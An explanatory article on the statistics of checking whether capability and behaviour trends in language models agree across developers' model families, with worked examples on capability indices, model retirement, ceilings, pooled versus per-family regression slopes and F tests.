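# Testing whether trends in language model capability and behaviour hold across OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models

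## Model families, capability scores and trends

Large language models learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply to instructions. Developers replace them often, and each new model usually does better than the last on standard tests, called benchmarks. Much research therefore reports trends in which an ability or behaviour becomes more common, becomes rarer or changes direction as models become more capable. A cross-family check tests whether the same trend appears separately among the models of several developers, most often OpenAI (the GPT models), Google (Gemini) and Anthropic (Claude).

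The check is useful because a trend within one developer's models has at least two possible explanations. Rising capability may cause it, in which case other developers' models should show it too. Or the trend may reflect changes the developer made to its training data or methods between releases. Capability and training choices change together within a single line of models, so data from that line alone will not separate their effects.

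### A trend found only in GPT models

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared three prompts on three OpenAI models, using grade-school mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added an instruction to think step by step, known as chain-of-thought prompting. The third, Khan's own "Sculpting" prompt, told the model to act as a pure mathematical reasoning engine, to use only the numbers and relationships in the problem and to apply no outside common sense.

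| Model | Problems | Question only | Chain of thought | Sculpting | Sculpting minus chain of thought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% | +2 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% | +4 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% | −2 |
| GPT-5 | 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% | −2.36 |

The strict rules helped the two weaker models and hurt the strongest, a reversal that Khan calls the "Prompting Inversion". Khan's analysis of the errors suggests why. In a problem about the cost of 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt adjusted twice for guests who would not turn up, a mistake that the strict rules prevented. The same rules led GPT-5 to read problems too literally, for example by taking "two times older" to mean three times as old.

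The evidence for the harm on GPT-5 is stronger than the evidence for the benefit on GPT-4o. Khan gave each model each problem once and calculated no confidence intervals. The benefit on GPT-4o was four problems in 100, with a standard error of about three percentage points if the two runs are treated as independent samples. The harm on GPT-5 was 31 problems in 1,317, nearly three standard errors by the same rough calculation.

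A larger sample of GPT-4o answers would not show whether the inversion occurs in language models generally or only in OpenAI's. Khan writes that the effect might be specific to GPT's training or might extend to Claude, Gemini and Meta's Llama. Khan's tentative explanation is that developers adjust their models using human ratings of replies, and if the raters mostly write short, plain instructions, the models may come to work best with instructions of that kind. Companies may or may not differ in this practice. According to user guidance for Claude Fable 5, quoted in the LessWrong post *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities*, prompts written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for the new one. This hints at something similar at Anthropic, but it is advice to customers, not a measured comparison of prompts.

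### What counts as a family

A model family, or line, is the series of models that one developer releases. A generation is the models in a family that are released at around the same time, and a size tier is a larger or smaller model within a generation. For instance, GPT-6.2 is a generation with two tiers, Astra and Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as an efficient model for everyday work.

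A model's generation and tier are separate, and neither measures capability. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, gives GPT-6.2 Sol a score of 57 on the firm's composite index. GPT-6 Astra, the top tier of an earlier generation, has the same score, but Sol costs about 15% as much per task. Sorting models by release date therefore separates two that have the same capability score.

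Khan describes the three OpenAI models as three generations, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are two sizes of the same generation. The effect reverses at the step to GPT-5, the only step that crosses a generation. OpenAI also had the most opportunity to change how it trains its models at that step, so a change in training is a stronger rival explanation there than between the two GPT-4o models.

Even with these definitions, "family" remains a loose term, because one brand can cover several kinds of difference:

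- New training runs. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits that model to work across pre-training (the long first stage, in which a model learns from text), reinforcement learning (later training by reward) and alignment. Two GPT models may therefore share a name and a developer but not much of their training.
- Distilled models. A developer can train a small model to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. The small model may then inherit its teacher's habits, and counting both as independent evidence for a trend overstates how much evidence there is.
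- Reasoning settings. Many models let the user choose how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Claude Opus 5 has five such levels, from low to max, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. The differences can be large: the guidance in *claude fable 5 and mythos 5 capabilities* has Fable 5 at low or medium effort often beating earlier models at the "xhigh" setting.

Models with different names can also be closely related. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). They should probably count as one data point when the trend is in mathematical ability, but they may need separate entries when it is in refusals of requests about biology or hacking, because the safeguards are then part of what the researcher is measuring. OpenAI's o1 and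 o3 lack the GPT name but belong to the OpenAI family when families are defined by developer.

### Capability on a single scale

Researchers need a measure of capability to say that a behaviour changes "as models become more capable". A single benchmark works poorly over long periods because it can't distinguish between models that all score near zero or near 100%, as weak models do on a hard test and strong models do on an easy one. A capability index gets around this by combining results from many benchmarks into one score.

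The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research institute Epoch AI maintains, is a widely used example. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, in work that Google DeepMind funded. For a given model and benchmark, the predicted score is

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a = 1, a model one unit above the benchmark's difficulty should score about 73%, a model two units above it 88%, and a model four units above it 98%, so equal gains in capability add less and less near the ceiling. A larger a makes the curve steeper: with a = 2, a lead of one unit is already enough for 88%.

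Ho and colleagues estimated the three quantities together, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the method can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Predicted scores stay the same if the same number is added to every C and D, or if every C and D is doubled and every a is halved. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale by convention. Ho and colleagues gave an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and on that scale GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65. Epoch AI rescales the public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense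 to call a model that scores 165 "10% more capable" than GPT-5. Differences can still be compared, so a rise from 100 to 110 is, in principle, as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in November 2026, a record 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). GPT-6.2 Astra was the other model at the top of the index that month, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The remaining scores below are for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

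| Model | Developer | ECI | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 | October 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 | October 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 157 | October 2026 |

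Small gaps in such a table call for caution because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results arrive, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. In the October figures, GPT-6 Astra has 169 points and Claude Fable 5.1 has 166, but Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives them 166 and 164. A trend should use scores from one version of the index.

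A single number also hides differences in what each developer's models do well. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 but a lower score on software engineering, 164 against 167. In 2025, Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a coding benchmark than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. They call this weak evidence that the labs optimise for different things. Two models with equal ECI scores are therefore not interchangeable in a cross-family check, and the choice of capability measure can affect whether families appear to agree.

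### Trends and slopes

A trend is the relation between a measured outcome and either capability or release date, across several models. Its slope is how much the outcome changes per unit of capability or time, and researchers usually estimate it by regression, which fits a line to the data. (The benchmark slope in the ECI formula is a different quantity, which describes a test rather than a series of models.) For example, Ho and colleagues estimated that the capability of the best available models rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That figure describes the leading models of all developers together, so any one family could be improving faster or more slowly.

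The ECI's zero point and unit are arbitrary, but model families' slopes can still be compared when capability is on the horizontal axis. Moving the zero point leaves every slope unchanged, and changing the unit multiplies them all by the same factor. A slope of 0.5 percentage points per ECI point means little on its own, but if one family's slope is twice another's, it stays twice as large whichever zero point and unit are used.

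A straight line can also misdescribe what happened. In Khan's 100-problem samples, the strict prompt's advantage over chain of thought went from +2 to +4 to −2 points across three models. A line fitted to those values, with the models evenly spaced, falls by two points per model, which suggests a steady decline even though the advantage grew at first.

### Four kinds of agreement

Researchers can mean several things when they report that a trend "holds across families". Two families agree in level if equally capable models from each show the same value of the outcome. They agree in sign if the outcome rises with capability in both, or falls in both. They agree in slope, which is stricter than agreement in sign, if the outcome changes by the same amount per unit of capability. They agree in shape if the curves have the same form, such as a rise that flattens out or a rise followed by a fall.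 Agreement between AI judges is a separate concept, meaning that several models give the same grade to the same answer.

Families can agree in slope and still be far apart in level. Suppose that two invented developers, lab A and lab B, test how often their models show some behaviour, as a percentage of conversations:

Lab A: rate = 10 + 0.5 × (ECI − 150)
Lab B: rate = 30 + 0.5 × (ECI − 150)

At an ECI of 150, the rates are 10% for lab A and 30% for lab B, and at 170 they are 20% and 40%. Both labs' rates rise by half a percentage point per ECI point, so the gap stays at 20 percentage points. A researcher who ignored which lab made each model could get the trend backwards. If lab B's models scored 140 and 150 and lab A's scored 160 and 170, a single line fitted to the four results would slope downwards by 0.3 percentage points per ECI point, even though the behaviour becomes more common within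 each lab. This is the main reason to analyse families separately before combining them.

The kind of agreement required between model families depends on the claim. A warning that models above a certain capability misbehave in a fifth of conversations holds across families only if their rates of misbehaviour are at similar levels. The claim that misbehaviour grows with capability requires only that the trend have the same sign in each family. Khan's inversion concerns the shape of the trend, with strict rules helping up to some capability and hurting beyond it. Claude and Gemini models could follow the same curve as GPT models but turn at a different capability. A study that tested only models between two families' turning points would then find that strict rules help one family and hurt the other, even though both follow the same pattern.

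## Choosing the models and the measure of capability

The design of a comparison of different developers' models can create or hide a difference in the slopes of their trends. This can happen if one developer's models are all weaker than another's, or if the researchers run them with different software. The main choices are which models to test, which measure of capability to put on the horizontal axis and how to keep the test conditions equal.

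### Which models to test

A straight line fits any two models perfectly, so a study needs at least three per family to measure scatter around the trend. Their spread in capability matters as much as their number. With the same amount of scatter, three models at ECI scores of 130, 150 and 170 give a slope with half the standard error of three models at 140, 150 and 160. Matching that precision within the narrower range would take four times as many models.

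The easiest way to get a wide range of capability is to combine small old models with large new ones, but this confounds capability with size. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models from ten providers to find out which tasks models choose when given a choice. Eleven came from the three largest American labs. The scores below are from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

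| Developer | Models | Index scores | Reasoning before answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 19, 37, 44, 53 | none, none, none, always |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21, 46, 57 | none, none, always |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b, o3, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 24, 38, 47, 57 | always, always, adaptive, adaptive |

The three families' capability ranges overlap well, from 24 to 53. Without that overlap, a bend in a trend that all the families share could look like a difference between them. But Anthropic's weakest model comes from its smallest tier and its strongest from its largest, and only the strongest reasons before it answers. A behaviour that depends on model size or reasoning would therefore look like a capability trend in the Claude line. This problem matters less because Wang and colleagues mostly analysed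 the 20 models together, rather than comparing the three families' slopes.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used models from a single tier in its main experiment, at the UK AI Security Institute: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Using one tier removes the problem of model size but shortens the period covered, which runs from May 2025 to March 2026. The experiment included no Gemini models.

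### Models that nobody can run any more

Developers also limit the choice of models by withdrawing old ones. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) built BusinessCaseBench, a benchmark of 615 questions from 238 business-school cases. They compared one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but measured progress over two years using only OpenAI models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4) because they could reliably access all four. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) cites a review of more than 4,600 studies in clinical medicine, in which ChatGPT and related OpenAI models made up about 66% of the models evaluated.

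Even the OpenAI series is losing models. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, GPT-4 Turbo was due to shut down on October 23, 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on December 11 and GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027. Only GPT-5.4 would then remain of the four. Khan's comparison of prompts also used GPT-5, so from December 11 nobody will be able to repeat it in full through OpenAI's standard service.

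Requests to retired Anthropic models fail. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Opus 4 as retired since June 2026 and Opus 4.5 as due to retire on January 22, 2027. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies. It still offers the retired Claude Opus 3 on request but has not committed to doing the same for every model.

Since October 8, 2026, Google has routed requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A researcher who requested all four by name would get answers from only two models, and might not notice. The results would show no change between 3.7 and 3.8, because both sets of answers would come from 3.8. Anthropic still serves five Opus models, from 4.6 to 5.5, so a study that starts now can follow the Opus tier much more closely than the Flash tier.

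The best protection against models being retired is to save their answers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a study that named fifteen hosted models, ten of which were no longer available by mid-July 2026, about a month after the measurements. It recommends treating the raw outputs as the main record and dating every measurement. Other researchers can then regrade the saved answers or fit the trend differently, but they can't find out how a retired model would have responded to a new prompt.

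### What to put on the horizontal axis

Release date is the easiest axis to use because it requires no judgement about what capability is. Its weakness is that a lab's training data and safety methods also change over time, and newer models are more likely to have been trained on an old benchmark's questions. Date and capability usually rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their correlation was 0.92 in a study of how sixty models respond to pressure. But a newer model is not always more capable. For example, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after o3, but it scores 14 points lower on the Intelligence Index.

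A capability index is closer to what most claims are about, but it depends on which benchmarks its makers chose. If the index contains many coding tests, models from a lab that concentrates on coding will score higher. When the outcome is itself a capability, the comparison is also partly circular, because mathematics scores, for example, are bound to rise with an index that includes mathematics benchmarks. Indices also don't cover every model. Epoch AI had no ECI score for four of the 20 models that Wang and colleagues tested. One of the four was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and without it only two Gemini models remain.

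Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is mostly unavailable for these labs. Of the 14 companies in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute for their final training runs. Even if the other labs disclosed this figure, it would leave out much of the compute used to develop a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments and for generating synthetic training data, which can improve a model without adding to the compute of its final run. Compute also doesn't reflect improvements in method, so a newer model may be more capable than an older one that used the same amount.

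Ranking models by release order within a family (first, second and so on) requires no outside data. But it treats every release as an equal step, so a lab that releases many small updates will appear to change more slowly. The BusinessCaseBench results show how much this can matter. The dates below are for the model versions, and GPT-4 Turbo refers to the April 2024 version.

| Model | Date | Score | Gain per release (points) | Gain per month (points) |
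|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 63.9% | | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 80.7% | 16.8 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 84.9% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 87.2% | 2.3 | 0.3 |

Progress slows sharply after GPT-4.1 when scores are plotted by rank, but plotting the same scores by date shows it continuing at nearly the same rate until GPT-5 and only then slowing. Anyone describing the shape of a trend therefore needs to specify the axis.

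### Swapping one index for another

Researchers can check how much the axis matters by replacing it and repeating the analysis. Wang and colleagues gave each model pairs of tasks and had it start on the one it chose. They found, for example, that more capable models had fewer circular preferences, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Their main measure of capability was the Intelligence Index. They then recalculated 15 correlations with six alternatives:

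- two versions of the LMArena ratings, which are based on users' votes between pairs of answers
- the ECI
- accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions
- release date
- Artificial Analysis's Coding Index

Fourteen of the 15 correlations kept their sign under all six. The exception was how often models chose the shorter version of a creative task, which was almost unrelated to capability to begin with.

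This is good evidence that the direction of the trends did not depend on one index, but weaker evidence about their size. The alternatives had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 with the Intelligence Index, so they were unlikely to reverse any but the weakest trends. The correlation with circular preferences was fairly stable, between −0.64 and −0.82, but the correlation with the length of freely written essays varied from 0.13 to 0.40. Some of that variation may come from differences in which models were included rather than from the measures, because GPQA scores were available for only 15 of the 20 models. Using the same models for every measure would show how much of the variation comes from the measures.

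The swap also used all the developers' models together, and a slope for each family can be much more sensitive to the choice of index. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the Intelligence Index rises by 10 points and the Coding Index by 22. Between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, they rise by 9 and 5. If some behaviour became 10 percentage points more common at both steps, the slopes for OpenAI and Anthropic would be 1.0 and 1.1 on the Intelligence Index, but 0.45 and 2.0 on the Coding Index. A cross-family study should therefore swap the index within each family and report whether the difference in slopes remains.

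### Keeping the test conditions equal

Many recent benchmarks test agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a command line. The software that runs an agent and supplies its prompts and tools is called a scaffold. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and that the scaffold matters more for weaker models. The choice of scaffold can therefore change the slope of a model family's trend as well as its level. A scaffold that mainly holds back the weaker models makes the family's progress look steeper.

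Epoch AI suggests using standardised software to compare models, and leading products such as Claude Code to find out how much the best models can do. Standardised software is therefore the natural choice for comparing model families, but it may suit one lab's models better than another's. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer programming interface instead of the common one that most services support. Anthropic offers only some of its features through the common interface. A study could use standardised software for its main analysis, then repeat the analysis with each lab's own software.

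Prompts seem to matter less on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the temperature (the randomness setting) for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant with 198 questions. Researchers could previously hold temperature constant across models, as Wang and colleagues did by setting it to 1.0. Anthropic has removed the setting from the latest version of its interface, and Google has deprecated it, so new studies will mostly have to accept each developer's default.

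Reasoning effort is harder to match because the labels differ between labs. McFadyen and colleagues used "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's, and limited both to 16,000 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text) per call. They also gave every model the same agent software and the same total token budget, which was much larger than usual. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by 11.7 percentage points on average, although the experiment used only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, increasing it from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points.

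Budgets can also affect the slopes of trends. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving once budgets reached a fairly low level, while the later models generally kept improving as budgets grew. A tight limit would probably have held back the newer models most and made progress look slower in both families.

McFadyen and colleagues also separated three ways in which a newer model can be better:

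- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent attempts.
- Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

Reach improved with newer generations on all six benchmarks in this analysis, reliability on five, and efficiency on four. These estimates pool OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they do not show whether the two families improved in the same way. Separating reach from reliability would help answer that question, because average scores can rise at the same rate for different reasons. One lab's models might go from 40% to 60% by solving new kinds of task, and another's by failing less often on tasks they could already solve.

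### Floors and ceilings

Scores level off near 100%, so a model family already scoring that high will have a nearly flat slope however fast its models improve. Suppose lab A has models with ECI scores of 110, 120 and 130, and lab B has models at 150, 160 and 170. All six models follow the ECI formula, with a benchmark slope of 0.1, and take an easier test with a difficulty of 120 and a harder one with a difficulty of 160.

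| Lab | ECI | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| A | 120 | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| A | 130 | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| B | 150 | 95.3% | 26.9% |
| B | 160 | 98.2% | 50.0% |
| B | 170 | 99.3% | 73.1% |

On the easier test, lab A gains 2.3 percentage points per ECI point and lab B gains 0.2. A researcher might wrongly conclude that capability has stopped helping lab B's models. On the harder test, with the same models from both labs, the two slopes swap because lab A's models score near zero.

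One remedy is to analyse log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of correct answers. On this scale the scores of both labs rise by 0.1 per ECI point on both tests. However, near 0% and 100%, small changes in score produce large changes in log-odds. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98 to 99 correct raises log-odds by 0.70, as much as seven ECI points would in this example, while going from 50 to 51 raises them by only 0.04. A score of 100 out of 100 has no finite log-odds. It is better to choose tests on which every family has models in the middle of the range, and to use log-odds as a check.

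Stricter grading can also leave more room for scores to differ. The main BusinessCaseBench score gives partial credit, and on that measure the models from the three labs were within 6.8 points of each other. When Patel and colleagues counted only answers that met every criterion, the gap grew to 17.6 points. The stricter score also suggests that a ceiling is probably not the whole explanation for OpenAI's slowdown after GPT-5, which Patel and colleagues suggest it may explain. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.1 points over GPT-5 on this score, although it met every criterion on just 47.6% of questions, which seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. Some criteria may be impossible to meet, though, since 6.2% were not met by any of the three labs' models.

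Misbehaviour rates can also hit a floor. If a lab's models almost never misbehave, the rate can't fall much further, so a flat slope is not evidence that the lab has failed to make its newer models safer. Reporting the rate itself alongside the slope makes such cases easy to recognise.

### What to fix before seeing the results

Most of these choices have reasonable alternatives, so a researcher who tries enough of them may be able to find either agreement or disagreement. Researchers should settle four things in writing before testing any models.

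The definition of a family should cover unclear cases, such as whether gpt-oss belongs with the GPT models and whether Claude Fable and Claude Opus form one line or two. The model list should include exact versions, effort settings and a rule for what to do if a developer withdraws a model partway through the study. For the capability axis, the study should name one main measure, the date of the scores and any alternative measures it will try.

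The study should also state how large a slope difference would matter. Suppose the families overlap across 20 ECI points, and a gap in misbehaviour that widened by 10 percentage points over that range would change a decision about which models to use. The threshold is then 10 / 20 = 0.5 percentage points per ECI point. A slope difference of 0.1 would widen the gap by only 2 percentage points, too little to matter for that decision even if it were statistically significant. Without a threshold, a study with few models may report that the families agree when its slope estimates are too uncertain to show whether they do.

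## Fitting a slope for each family and comparing slopes

A single regression line fitted to all developers' models can slope in the opposite direction from the trend within each family, as in the earlier example with ECI scores. The size of the error depends on how much the families differ in capability and in level.

### How a pooled line goes wrong

Two invented labs each test three models for some behaviour:

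| Lab | Capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30% |
| A | 2 | 28% |
| A | 3 | 26% |
| B | 4 | 50% |
| B | 5 | 48% |
| B | 6 | 46% |

Within each lab, the outcome falls by 2 percentage points per unit of capability, but a single line through all six models rises by about 4.7 points per unit. Lab B's models are more capable, and they also show much more of the behaviour, perhaps because lab B trains its models differently. Fitting a single line means treating the whole gap between the labs as an effect of capability.

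The pooled slope is a weighted average of the slope within the labs, which is −2, and the slope of the line joining the two labs' averages. That line goes from a capability of 2 and an outcome of 28 to a capability of 5 and an outcome of 48, so it rises by 20/3, or about 6.7. The weights depend on where the variation in capability comes from. The squared deviations of the six capability scores from their mean add up to 17.5, of which 4 comes from differences within the labs and 13.5 from the gap between them:

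pooled slope = (4 × (−2) + 13.5 × 6.67) / 17.5 ≈ 4.7

Testing models from both labs over the same range of capability would help, because the gap between the labs would then get no weight. Adding more models at the capability levels already tested would not change the weights.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, illustrate it with a drug whose higher doses are associated with better recovery in a whole population but worse recovery among men and among women. They argue that the mistake usually comes from applying a conclusion about one level, such as a population, to another, such as its subgroups. A customer choosing among the six models in the example can reasonably use the pooled line, since the more capable models do tend to show more of the behaviour, but the line is a bad guide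 to what happens when either lab improves its models.

*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) tested whether certain metrics tracked translation quality across 200 translation models trained with different settings. When the set included models trained with unusually large learning rates, the overall trend could be the opposite of the trends within groups.

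### Family intercepts and centring

The remedy is to give each family its own intercept and fit a common slope:

outcome = a(family) + b × capability + error

The slope b then depends only on differences between models in the same family. Centring gives the same slope. To centre the data, subtract each family's mean capability and mean outcome from its own models' values, then fit one line to the results. In the example, both labs' models become (−1, +2), (0, 0) and (1, −2), and the slope is −2. However, software given only the centred data will slightly understate the standard error, because its calculation doesn't account for the means already estimated for each family.

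In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree" and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of the others. If labs with more conventional models happened to make more of the recent releases, pooling would show models becoming more conventional over time even if no lab's models had changed. Parikh used centring to avoid this. With family averages removed, the correlation between release order and unusualness across 58 models from six developers was −0.27. Within size tiers it weakened to −0.12, too small to distinguish from zero.

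Family intercepts account for differences in level, but a common slope can still hide differences in trend. In Parikh's data, GPT and Gemini models became more conventional across releases. Claude models did too at first, but several of Anthropic's fifth-generation models reversed that trend. Detecting such a difference requires a separate slope for each family.

Family terms also keep a family with many models from dominating the results. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), which studies how mathematical ability carries over between languages, includes one so that many versions from one developer are not counted as independent observations.

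Comparing models only within families leaves less variation in capability, which makes the fitted slopes more sensitive to measurement error. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the standard deviation of capability was 0.81 across all model versions but 0.45 within developers, after statistical controls. The capability scores had a typical error of 0.11. Because capability is on the horizontal axis, this error flattens the fitted slope, by about 2% across all versions and 7% within developers. By a similar calculation, it would flatten the slope by about 30% in a family whose scores had a standard deviation of only 0.2. Two labs with identical true slopes could therefore seem to have different ones because one released models that were closer together in capability.

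### Three labs with five models each

The next example compares slopes in a larger invented data set. Labs A, B and C are unrelated to the two labs above, and each has five models with capability scores from 0 to 4.

| Capability | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 30% | 13% |
| 1 | 23% | 37% | 13% |
| 2 | 34% | 39% | 23% |
| 3 | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 46% | 53% | 38% |
| **Slope (points per unit)** | 6 | 5 | 7 |
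| **Standard error of slope** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The standard error of a slope is the typical scatter around the line divided by the square root of the summed squared deviations of capability from its mean. For each lab, the scatter is 3.16 points and the squared deviations add up to 10, so the standard error is 3.16 / √10 = 1.

Pooling does not distort the slope here because the three labs' models cover the same capability scores. The slope is 6 whether we fit one line through all 15 models or fit a common slope with a separate intercept for each family. But adding family intercepts reduces the standard error from 1.4 to 0.58, because differences in level between labs no longer count as noise.

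A single regression can estimate all three slopes. With lab A as the reference, it is

outcome = a + a₁B + a₂C + bx + d₁(B × x) + d₂(C × x) + error

where x is capability, B equals 1 for lab B's models and 0 for all others, and C does the same for lab C. The coefficient b is lab A's slope, 6. The coefficients on the two products are slope differences from lab A: d₁ is −1 for lab B and d₂ is +1 for lab C. As the CBU statistics Wiki's *Interaction between a continuous variable and a 2 category variable* explains, comparing two groups' slopes is the same as testing the coefficient on such a product. The output does not directly list the difference between labs B and C, which is d₂ − d₁ = 2, the largest of the three.

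The standard error of a difference between two independent slopes is the square root of their summed squared standard errors:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in slope between labs C and B is 2.0 ± 2.26 × 1.41, or −1.2 to 5.2. The multiplier 2.26 comes from the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, which is 15 models minus the three intercepts and three slopes. *SPSS and SAS programs for comparing Pearson correlations and OLS regression coefficients* (Weaver and Wuensch, 2013) gives the version for two separate regressions. With only labs B and C, that version has 6 degrees of freedom, and the interval widens to −1.5 to 5.5. Using all three labs is more precise but assumes that results scatter equally around each lab's line. Where they don't, the CBU page recommends tests with adjusted standard errors.

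The formula also assumes that the two slopes come from different models. If the models are the same, errors in the two slopes may be related, so adding the squared standard errors would not be valid. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared two slopes measured on the same 29 models. They studied how much models gain from reasoning step by step instead of answering directly. On competition mathematics, when they only asked for a direct answer, the gain rose by 0.033 points for each point of direct-answer accuracy. When they cut answers short to leave no room for reasoning, it rose by 1.066 points. The difference was −1.033, with a 95% interval of −1.501 to −0.427. The interval also excluded zero when they resampled whole families.

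They then checked whether larger models gained more within each developer's series of sizes, as earlier research had reported. On the same benchmark, this held in seven of eight series when they asked for a direct answer, but in only four when they forced one. So the number of families that show a trend can depend heavily on how a study measures the outcome.

Differences between slopes are harder to estimate than a common slope. In the three-lab data, the standard error is 0.58 for the common slope and 1.41 for a difference between two labs, nearly 2.5 times as large. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences models' behaviour, gives this wider uncertainty as one reason for not pursuing such interactions between lab and capability further. A study can therefore show that a behaviour becomes more common as capability increases but provide very little evidence about whether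 it does so equally fast at each lab.

### Testing all the slopes together

Three families give three pairwise slope differences, which an F test can check together. The test compares the scatter among the estimated slopes with the scatter expected from noise alone.

Laboratory scientists face nearly the same problem when several laboratories measure how a response changes with dose. Takeshita, Ikeuchi and Suzuki (2026), in *Statistical Evaluation of Measurement Precision in Linear Dose-Response Relationships via Interlaboratory Studies*, give each laboratory its own intercept and slope. For m laboratories with n measurements each, all at the same doses, the test divides the variance among slopes by the residual variance. Replacing doses with capability scores gives, for the three labs:

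Variance among slopes = 10 × [(6 − 6)² + (5 − 6)² + (7 − 6)²] / (3 − 1) = 10

Residual variance = 90 / (15 − 6) = 10

F = 10 / 10 = 1.0

The 10 in the first line is the sum of squared deviations of capability, and the 90 is the sum of squared residuals across the three labs. The degrees of freedom are m − 1 = 2 and mn − 2m = 9. The p-value is about 0.41, which means that if the three true slopes were equal, about 41% of such studies would give an F of at least 1.0.

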